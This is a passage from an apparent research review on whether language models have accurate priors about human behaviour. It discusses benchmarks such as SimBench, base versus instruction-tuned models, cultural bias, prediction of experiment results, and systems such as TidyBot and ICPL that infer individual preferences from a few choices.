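Researchers have since found similar errors in other tasks. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. A player who expects the others to work this out should pick about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart", whether the prompt described their opponents as first-year students or experienced scientists. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

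This bias may come partly from training after the pretraining stage. Liu and colleagues suggested that books and articles give a flattering picture of human reasoning because editors remove the mistakes, but all the models they tested had also been trained further. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared base models with versions tuned on human preferences. In games played only once, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. Human choices in these games correlated with that equilibrium at 0.62, so expecting rational play is often a good approximation.

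The errors don't always lean towards rationality. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models played the part of people forecasting sales. When demand was stable, the best weight to give the latest fluctuation was 0, but people gave it 0.59. When demand was unstable, the best weight was 0.94 and people gave it 0.89. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so they were closer than people to the best forecast when demand was stable and further from it when demand was unstable.

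Models' own choices are weaker evidence of what they expect people to do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default, and *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) found a human-like bias in how models value rewards. Neither result shows what the models would predict a person would do. Current models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, which made predictions more rational in Liu and colleagues' tests. They may also be better at recalling what psychologists have found about gambling, so their score on choices13k is hard to guess.

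### Accurate expectations and shared ones

A model's expectations about people can match what people actually do or what they believe about each other. GPT-4's expectations about the pharaohs were closer to the facts than to popular belief. The models' expectations about behaviour were partly wrong for gambles, but their expectations for sweets closely matched how people judge one another.

"Commonsense priors" could refer to either, and Kwon and colleagues' method can benefit from both. A user who picks three negotiations to show what she wants presumably expects whoever reads them to draw the usual conclusions. A model that shares people's assumptions about each other should interpret her examples as she intended, even if those assumptions are slightly wrong.

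But some examples are only records of what a person did. Suppose a user once took a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $12. A model with a prior that people maximise expected value might infer that she is unusually cautious and train an agent that settles for poor offers, although many people would make the same choice. Here the model needs an accurate prior about behaviour, and a prior that matches people's own beliefs about behaviour could lead to the wrong inference about her.

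Text can teach a model widely shared beliefs whether or not they are true. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) used 199 pairs of categories and features to study how strongly base models associate the two. Most of the pairs that came from human studies concerned objects, such as lemons being yellow, or stereotypes about nationality, such as Japanese people being hardworking. Another 16 were gender stereotypes. Mun and colleagues chose the nationality stereotypes partly by how many people agreed with them, not by whether they were true.

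Mun and colleagues tested whether the models adjusted these associations to the context. "Fast" should become more likely after "airplanes with strong engines are" than after "airplanes are", and less likely if the engines are broken. An irrelevant detail, such as the airplanes being red, should make little difference. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details. The smallest Pythia model succeeded 71% of the time, and some of the larger ones 96%. But details that should have strengthened the association did so about half the time in the largest models, compared with 82% in the smallest. Details that should have weakened it relative to irrelevant ones did so about half the time at every size.

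These rates combine results for objects and people. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and much larger models may do better. If they don't, a model might expect a wealthy user to bargain hard, and might not adjust that expectation enough when she says she is selling to a friend.

The researchers found only weak links between these results and how often a category and its feature appeared together in the pretraining text. To test the text's effect directly, they trained small networks on children's stories with two invented facts added, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast. A network trained only on plain repetitions of these facts kept the association despite irrelevant details 90% of the time, but strengthened it in the right contexts only 3% of the time. When the stories instead described the circumstances in which each fact did or didn't hold, those figures were 35% and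 62%. The network trained on a mixture of all the kinds of text did best overall, but it passed only 51% of the comparisons.

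## Comparing model predictions with what people do

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers a much broader range of human behaviour than gambles and sweets. It combines 20 existing datasets of people's answers and choices, including opinion surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, ratings of jokes and the gambles from choices13k. The participants came from more than 130 countries.

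The model has to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The prompt describes the group and gives the question but contains no examples, so the model can rely only on its prior. About half of the 13,500 test cases concern a broad population, such as American workers on a crowdsourcing site. The others concern a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

### The SimBench score

The score starts from the total variation distance between the human answers *P* and the prediction *Q*. This is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to make the two match:

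$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

If people split 70 to 30 and the model predicts 60 to 40, the distance is 0.1. A uniform guess *U*, which gives every option the same share, would predict 50 to 50 and be 0.2 away. The score is the proportion of that error that the model avoids:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right) = 100\left(1 - \frac{0.1}{0.2}\right) = 50$$

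A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. A prediction of 40 to 60 would be further from the truth than the uniform guess, so it would score −50.

When people split evenly, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.25, the prediction of 60 to 40 scores 60 instead of 50.

The score doesn't show in which direction a model is wrong. If people split 70 to 30, the simple formula gives a score of 40 both to a prediction of 58 to 42, which overstates how much people disagree, and to a prediction of 82 to 18, which understates it.

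### How well the models did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. On average, it assigned about 19% of people's answers to the wrong option, compared with 35% for a uniform guess. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20. The ten that scored below zero all had 13 billion parameters or fewer. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so current ones may do better.

Even someone who knew exactly what share of people prefer each option would score below 100 on some datasets, because the samples are small. Choices13k has only about 17 answers per question, so if 70% of people prefer a gamble, the share in the sample will differ from 70% by about 9 percentage points on average. Most of the other datasets have at least 100 answers per question, so sampling error accounts for little of the shortfall.

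Scores generally rose with model size, by roughly the same amount each time the number of weights multiplied by a given factor. The Qwen2.5 family shows the trend and a large difference between base and instruction-tuned models:

| Weights | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
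| 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Larger models did not always score higher. The tuned Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters did no better than the one with 12 billion, and the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2, compared with 4.1 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

More reasoning made little difference to the scores. A higher reasoning setting raised o4-mini's score by 1.2 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by 1.3 when it reasoned before answering. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, which would fit the bias Liu and colleagues found with gambles. Broad knowledge seems to matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but at 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics.

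The models were best at predicting answers to ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes. They were worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas, and even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and how funny people find jokes. Judging negotiations requires expectations about conduct as well as opinions, so the high survey scores probably overstate how well suited a model is to the task.

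When the prompt specified a narrower group, the scores of five leading models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so this is close to a worst case. But it is the relevant case when a user's wishes differ from the average and the model has to adjust its predictions using information about her.

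### Knowledge or the way of asking

If pretraining gives models their knowledge of people, base models should already have it. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored only 15.90. This low score may not count against Kwon and colleagues' explanation, because Hu and colleagues tested base and tuned models differently. They used the probability that base models gave to each answer letter as the next token, but asked tuned models to state percentages.

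The benchmark scores base models on token probabilities and tuned models on the percentages they state, because tuned models scored much lower on token probabilities, in many cases far below zero. The same model can therefore appear to know a fair amount about people or nothing at all, depending on the method. The benchmark doesn't test base models on stated percentages, so it can't show by itself how much of the gap between base and tuned models is a difference in knowledge.

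Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions where people agreed and questions where they didn't. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of about 76 to 24 between two options), and above that the base models did better.

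They attribute this to the two kinds of training. A base model learns to give some probability to everything people write, while tuning rewards a model for finding one good answer. That is plausible, but uniform guessing, which requires no knowledge of people, is also most accurate where people disagree. It is exactly right when people split 50 to 50 between two answers and off by 45 points when they split 95 to 5. Some of the base models did little better than uniform guessing overall, so their relative success on divisive questions is weak evidence that they have learned how opinion divides.

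Hu and colleagues used a causal mediation analysis to separate the effects of tuning. It estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's predictions. Tuning lowered this entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so tuning lowered the models' scores by about 1.7 points by making their predictions less spread out. Its other effects added 6.5 points, for a net gain of 4.7.

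They attribute the 6.5 points to tuned models being better at following instructions and reasoning about the group in the prompt. But every tuned model in these data also switched from token probabilities to stated percentages, so part of the 6.5 points could come from that switch. The analysis controlled for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed, but none of these controls can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the switch.

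Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, made the missing comparison on a smaller scale. They tested three base models and their tuned versions using the same two methods. In one, the model stated what percentage of a group would choose each answer. In the other, it played an interview participant many times, and a second language model sorted its replies into the survey's categories. Both methods used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 American survey, asked for the whole population and for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes.

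The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better. A uniform guess scores 0.271.

| Model | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: tuned | Played participants: base | Played participants: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

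When the base models stated percentages, two of the three did better than a uniform guess. The 32-billion-parameter base model's error was 18% lower than the uniform guess's, and its tuned version's was 32% lower. So the base models had learned something about American opinion from pretraining, but a gap between base and tuned models remained even when both answered the same question. The method may still explain some of that gap, since tuning teaches models to do tasks like filling in a table of percentages on request.

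Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those in SimBench, had an error of 0.142, which is 48% lower than that of a uniform guess. Anthropic has not released a base version of it, so nobody outside the company can measure how much of this ability comes from pretraining.

The results were almost the reverse when models played the participants. Tuned models did far worse than a uniform guess because they kept giving nearly the same reply. Base models varied more, and their variation partly reflected real differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the models' answers. Base models got roughly right which pairs were close and which were far apart, but their differences were only about 70% as large as those in the survey. Tuned models made the differences about twice as large as they really were, which suggests stereotyping.

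A tuned model can thus describe the spread of opinion in a group but fail to reproduce it when answering as a member. This resembles *AutoElicit*'s finding that a model gave better priors when asked for them than it used. It also complicates the case for text-davinci-002, the model Kwon and colleagues chose, because tuning may have made it better at answering their questions while narrowing the range of people it could represent.

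### Whose behaviour the models expect

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. The answers of models trained on human feedback tended to reflect only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, the answers of text-davinci-003, the successor to Kwon and colleagues' model, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

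This figure shows how the model itself would answer a survey. Santurkar and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities of the model's own answers, a method that Hu and colleagues later found to work badly for tuned models. The model might have given a much more realistic number if asked what share of Americans approved of Biden. When Hu and colleagues asked newer models for percentages on questions from the same collection, the best scored about 60.

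This narrowness still matters for proxy rewards. Kwon and colleagues prompt the model for a single verdict on a negotiation, not an estimate of how people's verdicts would divide. If tuning has concentrated the model's answers on one group's view of what counts as "considerate", the model will judge the agent by that view unless the user's examples illustrate a different one.

Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?*, found that models' answers on psychological tasks most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance weakened as populations differed more from these societies, with a correlation of −0.70. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) traces such biases to the internet text in the training data.

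Later work by Atari's group suggests that the language of the prompt is not the main reason models underestimate the moral values of non-Western populations. PsyPost reports that the researchers surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in the same local languages. The models still underestimated those values. Atari noted that the models' estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press.

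SimBench gives a more favourable impression, since some of the best results were on Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. But Hu and colleagues used English versions of all the questions, and the main test combines dozens of countries, so errors about one can cancel out errors about another. The models may well have a usable prior for Africans as a whole but a poor one for people in a particular country, such as Mali.

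With Kwon and colleagues' method, the number of examples a user has to provide would then depend on where she comes from. A Dutch user might need three, while a user whose compatriots write little online would need more, because her first examples would have to correct the model's initial predictions. The comparisons of Western and non-Western populations make this likely, but they measure accuracy before the model has seen any examples, not how quickly it learns from them.

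### Predicting the results of experiments

The best results come from a different task, predicting the effects measured in experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. In such an experiment, one group might read an argument for a climate policy before rating the policy, while another rates it without reading anything. The effect is the difference between their average ratings.

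The researchers had GPT-4 simulate both groups and took the difference between their answers as its prediction. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report in the German newspaper taz on the version later published in *Nature*, the model received the study's design, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants with details such as age, education and political party. The correlation between its predictions and the real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

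GPT-4 did very well here, while much newer models score only 30 to 40 on SimBench, but the two studies measure different things. This one measures how well predicted effects correlate with real ones, whereas SimBench measures how close the predicted shares of people giving each answer are to the real shares. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%, and the model predicts a rise from 70% to 80%. The model has the direction right, but it doubles the effect and is off by 20 to 25 points on how many people support the policy. If it doubled every effect, its correlation with the real effects would still be a perfect 1, because multiplying all the predictions by two doesn't change the correlation. GPT-4's errors were partly of this kind, as taz reports that it overestimated effects about twofold, and so did human forecasters.

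The correlation is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned what kinds of things influence Americans and how strong those influences are relative to each other. Such knowledge would help a model predict that an insulting offer annoys people more than a slow reply, but it is less useful for predicting how annoyed a given user must be before she walks away.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found a large difference between model generations when they compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people see each other. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also classed Kwon and colleagues' model as GPT-3.5, though it may not be the version that Lippert and colleagues tested. This is only one study, but it gives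 reason to doubt that the model behind the 2023 claim already had the knowledge GPT-4 showed.

Predictions are less reliable when effects depend on circumstances. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) describes rerunning 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with language models in place of participants. *The AI interviewer* reports that in a version with 154 experiments and GPT-4 alone, the model reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when people bargain hard with strangers but not with friends, and a user's wishes often depend on circumstances in this way.

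In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) moved from surveys to experiments on real-world behaviour. Their automated method predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with 78% accuracy, but it did less well on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In Hewitt and colleagues' project, accuracy was also much lower for a second set of 15 large studies, some of them field experiments.

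### Could the models have seen the answers?

A model trained on a study's results can reproduce them without having learned how people generally behave. Chen and colleagues' experiments come from well-known economics papers, so some of the 78% may come from memorised results.

Hu and colleagues argue that this contamination is unlikely to explain the SimBench scores. Most of the raw data is in statistical files that web crawls can't easily read as text, and a model that had seen individual answers would still have to add them up by group. They also point out that the best models score only about 60 even on the questions most likely to be in training data, and that scores rise steadily with size. These are reasons to think memorisation is limited, but they don't test for it. Pollsters publish many of their totals on ordinary web pages, and a model that scores 60 may have memorised some of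 them. Larger models also memorise more, which could contribute to the rise in scores with size.

A stronger test uses results that could not have been in the model's training data. For the unpublished studies in Hewitt and colleagues' collection that met this condition, the correlation was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole set, so memory of the results can't explain GPT-4's success.

TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes another test, by Monsa, Zohar and Arzy in Jerusalem. They had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 predicted the average answer to each item before 600 people filled in both questionnaires. Its predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric items and 0.85 for the astrological ones. Astrology being false doesn't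 matter here, because GPT-4 only had to predict how people tend to describe themselves.

New studies often resemble old ones, so a model could do well in such tests by drawing on results of similar experiments from its pretraining data. It would still be applying prior knowledge about people to a new case, which is what Kwon and colleagues' explanation requires.

### Training a model on human choices

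Another way to find out what pretraining leaves out is to train a model directly on human behaviour and see how much its predictions improve. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B on Psych-101, a text dataset of more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They presented the result as a model of human cognition that can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

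Critics dispute what the predictions show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people think and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines in detail the two-step task, an experiment in which a first choice affects which options come next. Some people plan ahead, while others repeat whatever brought a reward last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture when it does the task by itself, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first step.

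This dispute matters more for psychology than for Kwon and colleagues' claim, because a prior about human behaviour only has to predict behaviour, however the model does so. Centaur's log loss on the two-step task was 0.51, which means it typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. People's choices in this task are partly random, so no model could come close to 100%.

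Training on millions of laboratory choices improved Centaur's predictions in other areas, but seemingly by less than general instruction tuning did. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model it started from and 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama of the same size. The methods of asking differed, so the comparison with instruction tuning may not hold. Minitaur, a version with only 8 billion weights, scored 14.5, so the benefit did not simply increase with size.

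*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that much smaller models outperformed GPT-4o by about 13% after similar training on responses from 210 experiments. If pretraining had already given the models an accurate prior about human behaviour, this training would have added less. But the models may already have had the knowledge and learned mainly how to express it as a prediction. The gap between stated percentages and token probabilities shows how large such an effect can be.

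### From a group to one person

Even a perfect SimBench score would not show that a model's prior is good enough for learning one person's wishes. If 70% of people accept an offer and the model predicts exactly 70%, it scores 100, but that figure does not indicate whether a particular user would accept.

How much a model can learn about a user from one example depends on what it knows about which traits go together, and the benchmark doesn't test that knowledge. Suppose that 70% of people give way on price and 70% give way on delivery dates. In one population the same people do both, while in another the two habits are unrelated. A model can predict both percentages perfectly without knowing which population it is dealing with. But if a user refuses to give way on price, she is certain to refuse on delivery dates in the first population and has only a 30% chance of refusing in the second.

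There is some evidence that pretraining gives models prior knowledge of human behaviour. Monsa and colleagues asked GPT-4 how strongly the answers to different questions would be related, and TechRadar reports that its estimates correlated at 0.74 and 0.69 with the real relationships in the two questionnaires. The researchers had not yet collected the answers when they asked, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the relationships. But many items in personality questionnaires are near-paraphrases of each other, and someone who understood the wording could predict that the answers to those items would agree.

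Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave three language models the background and earlier answers of members of a long-running survey panel, and had them predict the same people's answers to questions asked after the models' training data ended. These histories improved the predicted spread of answers across the group, especially for stable attributes and values. Predictions for individuals remained limited, and the simulated people did not reproduce the way real people's answers cluster. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a similar conclusion from a newer study of "digital twins", models set up to answer as particular people.

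Reported accuracy for individuals can be misleading, because much of it comes from information about the group. If 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, predicting "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time. Some studies divide this accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If that rate is 85%, the adjusted accuracy is 94%, even though the model used no information about any individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that measure accuracy on raw answers, and argues that richer descriptions of a person do not make the models faithful to that person.

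Jia found that predictions were best for questions on which people vary little and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst for rare or subjective answers. The choice of model mattered less. A learner with a strong prior about typical people would show this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show that the models were using such a prior, because rare answers are hard for any method to predict.

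## Systems that infer a person's preferences from a few choices

It is hard to predict an individual from her past choices, partly because any two options differ in many ways at once and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, and nobody would guess that she likes names from early in the alphabet, although that fits her choice just as well.

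As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, an observer can rule out such explanations only by making assumptions about people. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether a language model can supply those assumptions.

### Giving every difference equal standing

The standard method starts by describing each option *a* as a list of numbers, φ(*a*). Here the list comes from an embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. If δ is the list for one option minus the list for the other, and θ holds the weight that a person puts on each number, then the chance that she picks *a* over *a′* is

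$$P(a \succ a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot \delta}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta = \phi(a) - \phi(a')$$

With two options, this is the formula psychologists use for choices between sets of sweets, except that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features.

Each list in this study has 4,096 numbers, and each participant made only 20 choices, so many sets of weights would fit a participant's choices perfectly. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, which tends to spread the weight across every feature that differed between the options. Suppose Brown is one unit ahead of Penn State on small classes and one unit ahead in the alphabet, and the fitted model gives each feature a weight of 0.5. If Amherst is also one unit ahead of Williams in the alphabet and the two colleges are otherwise alike, the model gives the student a 62% chance of choosing Amherst, whereas a sensible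 observer would say 50%.

A language model gives sensible reasons when asked to explain the student's choice in words. The standard method doesn't use this ability, even when the features come from a language model. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore used the written reasons to constrain the weights.

### From reasons to directions

Their method has five stages, and a language model does the work in the middle three:

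1. **Sampling pairs.** A program draws 100 pairs of options, such as two films, with some pairs much more alike than others.
2. **Writing reasons.** The language model imagines a large, diverse group of people choosing between the two, and gives five reasons for picking each.
3. **Condensing.** It merges the reasons into recurring themes, and the themes into a short list of qualities that an option can have more or less of, such as humour or suspense.
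4. **Scoring.** For each quality, it compares many pairs of options and judges which has more. A statistical model converts these verdicts into a score for every option.
5. **Finding directions.** A regression finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores for each quality.

The researchers kept ten qualities for each subject area in their experiments. Those for moral dilemmas included privacy, financial prudence and respect for tradition, and those for films included action, emotional depth and historical authenticity. The fitted model therefore learns only ten weights for each person, and it can attribute a choice only to these qualities, not to unrelated differences between the options.

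The language model supplies the ten directions, which are the same for everyone. Ordinary logistic regression then learns a participant's weights from their choices, which are never given to the language model. The regression starts with every weight at zero, so it has no built-in expectation that most people like humour. In Bayesian terms, the method limits the tastes a person might have without making any of them more probable than its opposite.

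### Two experiments with about 900 people

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the method on 450 people who judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable, and 449 people who chose which of two films they would rather watch. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model to all but one of a person's choices and used it to predict the remaining one.

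A third of the participants only made choices. The others also saw statements of what the model inferred from each choice, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". Some of these participants could confirm or remove each statement, while others could move it along a five-level scale. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten discovered directions, against ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
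| Adding confirmed or removed statements, against discovered directions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding statements rated on five levels, against discovered directions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Every gain except the −0.7 is statistically significant. Only the first row bears on the prior, and its baseline of random directions is very weak. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average about 0.24% of the variation between options, while the discovered ones capture about 15%. The researchers chose those ten from a longer list partly because they capture more variation. They also drew the random directions only once for each subject. Any ten directions along which the options clearly differ might have done better than random ones, whether or not people care about those differences.

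A comparison with principal components analysis (PCA) addresses much of this problem. PCA finds the ten directions that capture the most variation, about 26% for the dilemmas and 31% for the films, without using any ideas about why people choose. The discovered directions, which are based on the language model's reasons, predicted choices better than PCA on the dilemmas. On the films they did about equally well, while capturing only about half as much of the variation. The evidence that knowing people's reasons improves prediction therefore comes mainly from the dilemmas.

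Wojtowicz and colleagues use their Brown and Penn State example to criticise a model fitted to all 4,096 numbers, but they did not report results for one. With a suitable penalty on large weights, such a model might do better than ten random directions, so the 8.1 points do not measure how much the standard method loses by treating every difference as equally important.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people who cared strongly about two or three of the ten qualities, ignored the rest and chose with some randomness. These people's tastes matched the method's assumptions exactly, yet after 20 trials it predicted only 59% of their choices between actions and 65% of their choices between films. Some of the shortfall is due to the randomness in their choices, but even with the right list of qualities, 20 choices evidently aren't enough to know someone well.

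The gains from the statements are less certain. They ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 points with the settings used in the live experiment, and only the largest gain was significant. The larger figures in the table come from settings that the researchers chose afterwards, tuning the method on one group of participants and testing it on another. In both subjects, the statements helped less as the model saw more choices.

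People who confirmed or removed statements about films also preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although it did not predict their choices any better. A user's approval is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a system has inferred their preferences.

### Is the prior doing the work?

Kwon and colleagues' language model differed from the small network in much more than its knowledge of people. In the choice-only condition here, the two sides of the comparison differ only in the source of their directions. They have the same choices, embeddings, learning rule and number of directions.

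The learner is also a plain regression, so the gain can't come from a language model's skill at learning in context or at applying a rule explained in the prompt. This tests more directly than earlier work whether expectations about people reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The result on the dilemmas suggests that they do, at least when the expectations are about which qualities matter.

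A language model given the same 20 choices in a prompt might not use those expectations itself. *AutoElicit* found that GPT-3.5-turbo stated more informative priors than it seemed to use in its predictions, and the pipeline here uses only what the model states.

The experiments also don't show where the expectations came from. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute them to pretraining, but the model that wrote the reasons, Qwen3-32B, was instruction-tuned, so its list of what people care about in a dilemma may partly reflect the answers that developers rewarded. Researchers could repeat the stages with a base model, though it might fail at them because it follows instructions badly. They could also ask the same tuned model for ten clear differences between films that nobody would use to choose a film, such as the length of the title. If those directions predicted choices just as well, the language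 model's knowledge of people could not explain the results.

### A robot that learns where things go

Earlier systems applied language models to the same problem without such controls, but some of their comparisons help show what the prior contributes. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that tidies a room according to its owner's habits. The owner gives a few examples, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. A language model summarises these as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies it to new objects.

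The researchers tested this on 96 written scenarios, each with two examples for every place where objects could go. Random guessing would put about a third of new objects in the right place.

| Method | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Language model with no examples | 45.6% |
| Language model with examples | 78.5% |
| Same place as the most similar example, judged by CLIP | 83.7% |
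| Language model with examples, summarising them first | 91.2% |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Relying on common sense about where people keep things was only modestly more accurate than guessing, because the scenarios deliberately covered many different habits. It could also lead to mistakes. In one printed case, the model had the four examples above but still put black socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, just as it did with no examples. Writing out the rule first corrected both placements.

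CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. The real robot uses it to recognise objects, but this written test used it only to measure how similar two object names are. Putting each object with its nearest match worked better than giving the language model the examples directly. Much of what a learner needs here seems to be knowledge of objects, such as which ones are alike and in what respect. The model has this knowledge from training, but little of it is about people.

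Wu and colleagues also tried four language models, and the one that was most accurate without examples was not the most accurate with them. Using common sense alone, Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights, placed 49.6% of new objects correctly, compared with 45.6% for text-davinci-003. With examples and a summary, PaLM placed 75.7% correctly and text-davinci-003 placed 91.2%. Kwon and colleagues' model, text-davinci-002, also reached 75.7%, although it scored 12 points lower than PaLM without examples. The older models more often wrote summaries that just listed the examples, which is a failure to generalise rather than a lack of knowledge about households.

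### Asking questions instead of waiting for examples

A system can ask users questions instead of relying only on the examples they give. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. They called this generative active task elicitation (GATE). The 388 participants, split across six methods, said which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

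The researchers compared GPT-4's predictions after the questioning with its earlier predictions, which relied on the prior alone. Questioning improved the predictions in all three areas, though for email addresses only one of the three question styles produced a significant gain. People's answers varied, with an average uncertainty of 0.77 bits per question, about the same as a 77 to 23 split. Even a perfect prior about the whole group would still have left plenty to learn about each person.

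For articles, GPT-4 also learned significantly more from its own questions than from people's ratings of articles in an existing collection. This suggests that prior knowledge can also help a model decide what to ask. For example, someone who expects tennis fans to want either match reports or coaching tips can ask a fan which they prefer. But Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of good questions from the effect of the greater detail that people give in free-form answers.

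In the email task, users' own written descriptions made predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Users don't always know their own rules until they see a case, which is an argument for using examples or questions instead of instructions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that models can generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, but their success varies greatly with the task.

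### Preferences between videos

*In-Context Preference Learning* (ICPL; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to simulated robots. GPT-4 receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes six reward functions as computer programs. The researchers train a robot on each, someone picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos, and GPT-4 uses these choices to write six better functions. Five rounds require 49 comparisons between videos. In most of the experiments, a program replaced the person and ranked the videos by the task's true score.

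With those 49 comparisons, the method beat three standard ones that start with no knowledge and had 15,000. But the researchers also had GPT-4 write 30 reward functions with no feedback at all, and this shows where much of the advantage came from:

| Task (higher is better) | Best standard method, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4 without feedback | GPT-4 with 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
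| Humanoid running | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

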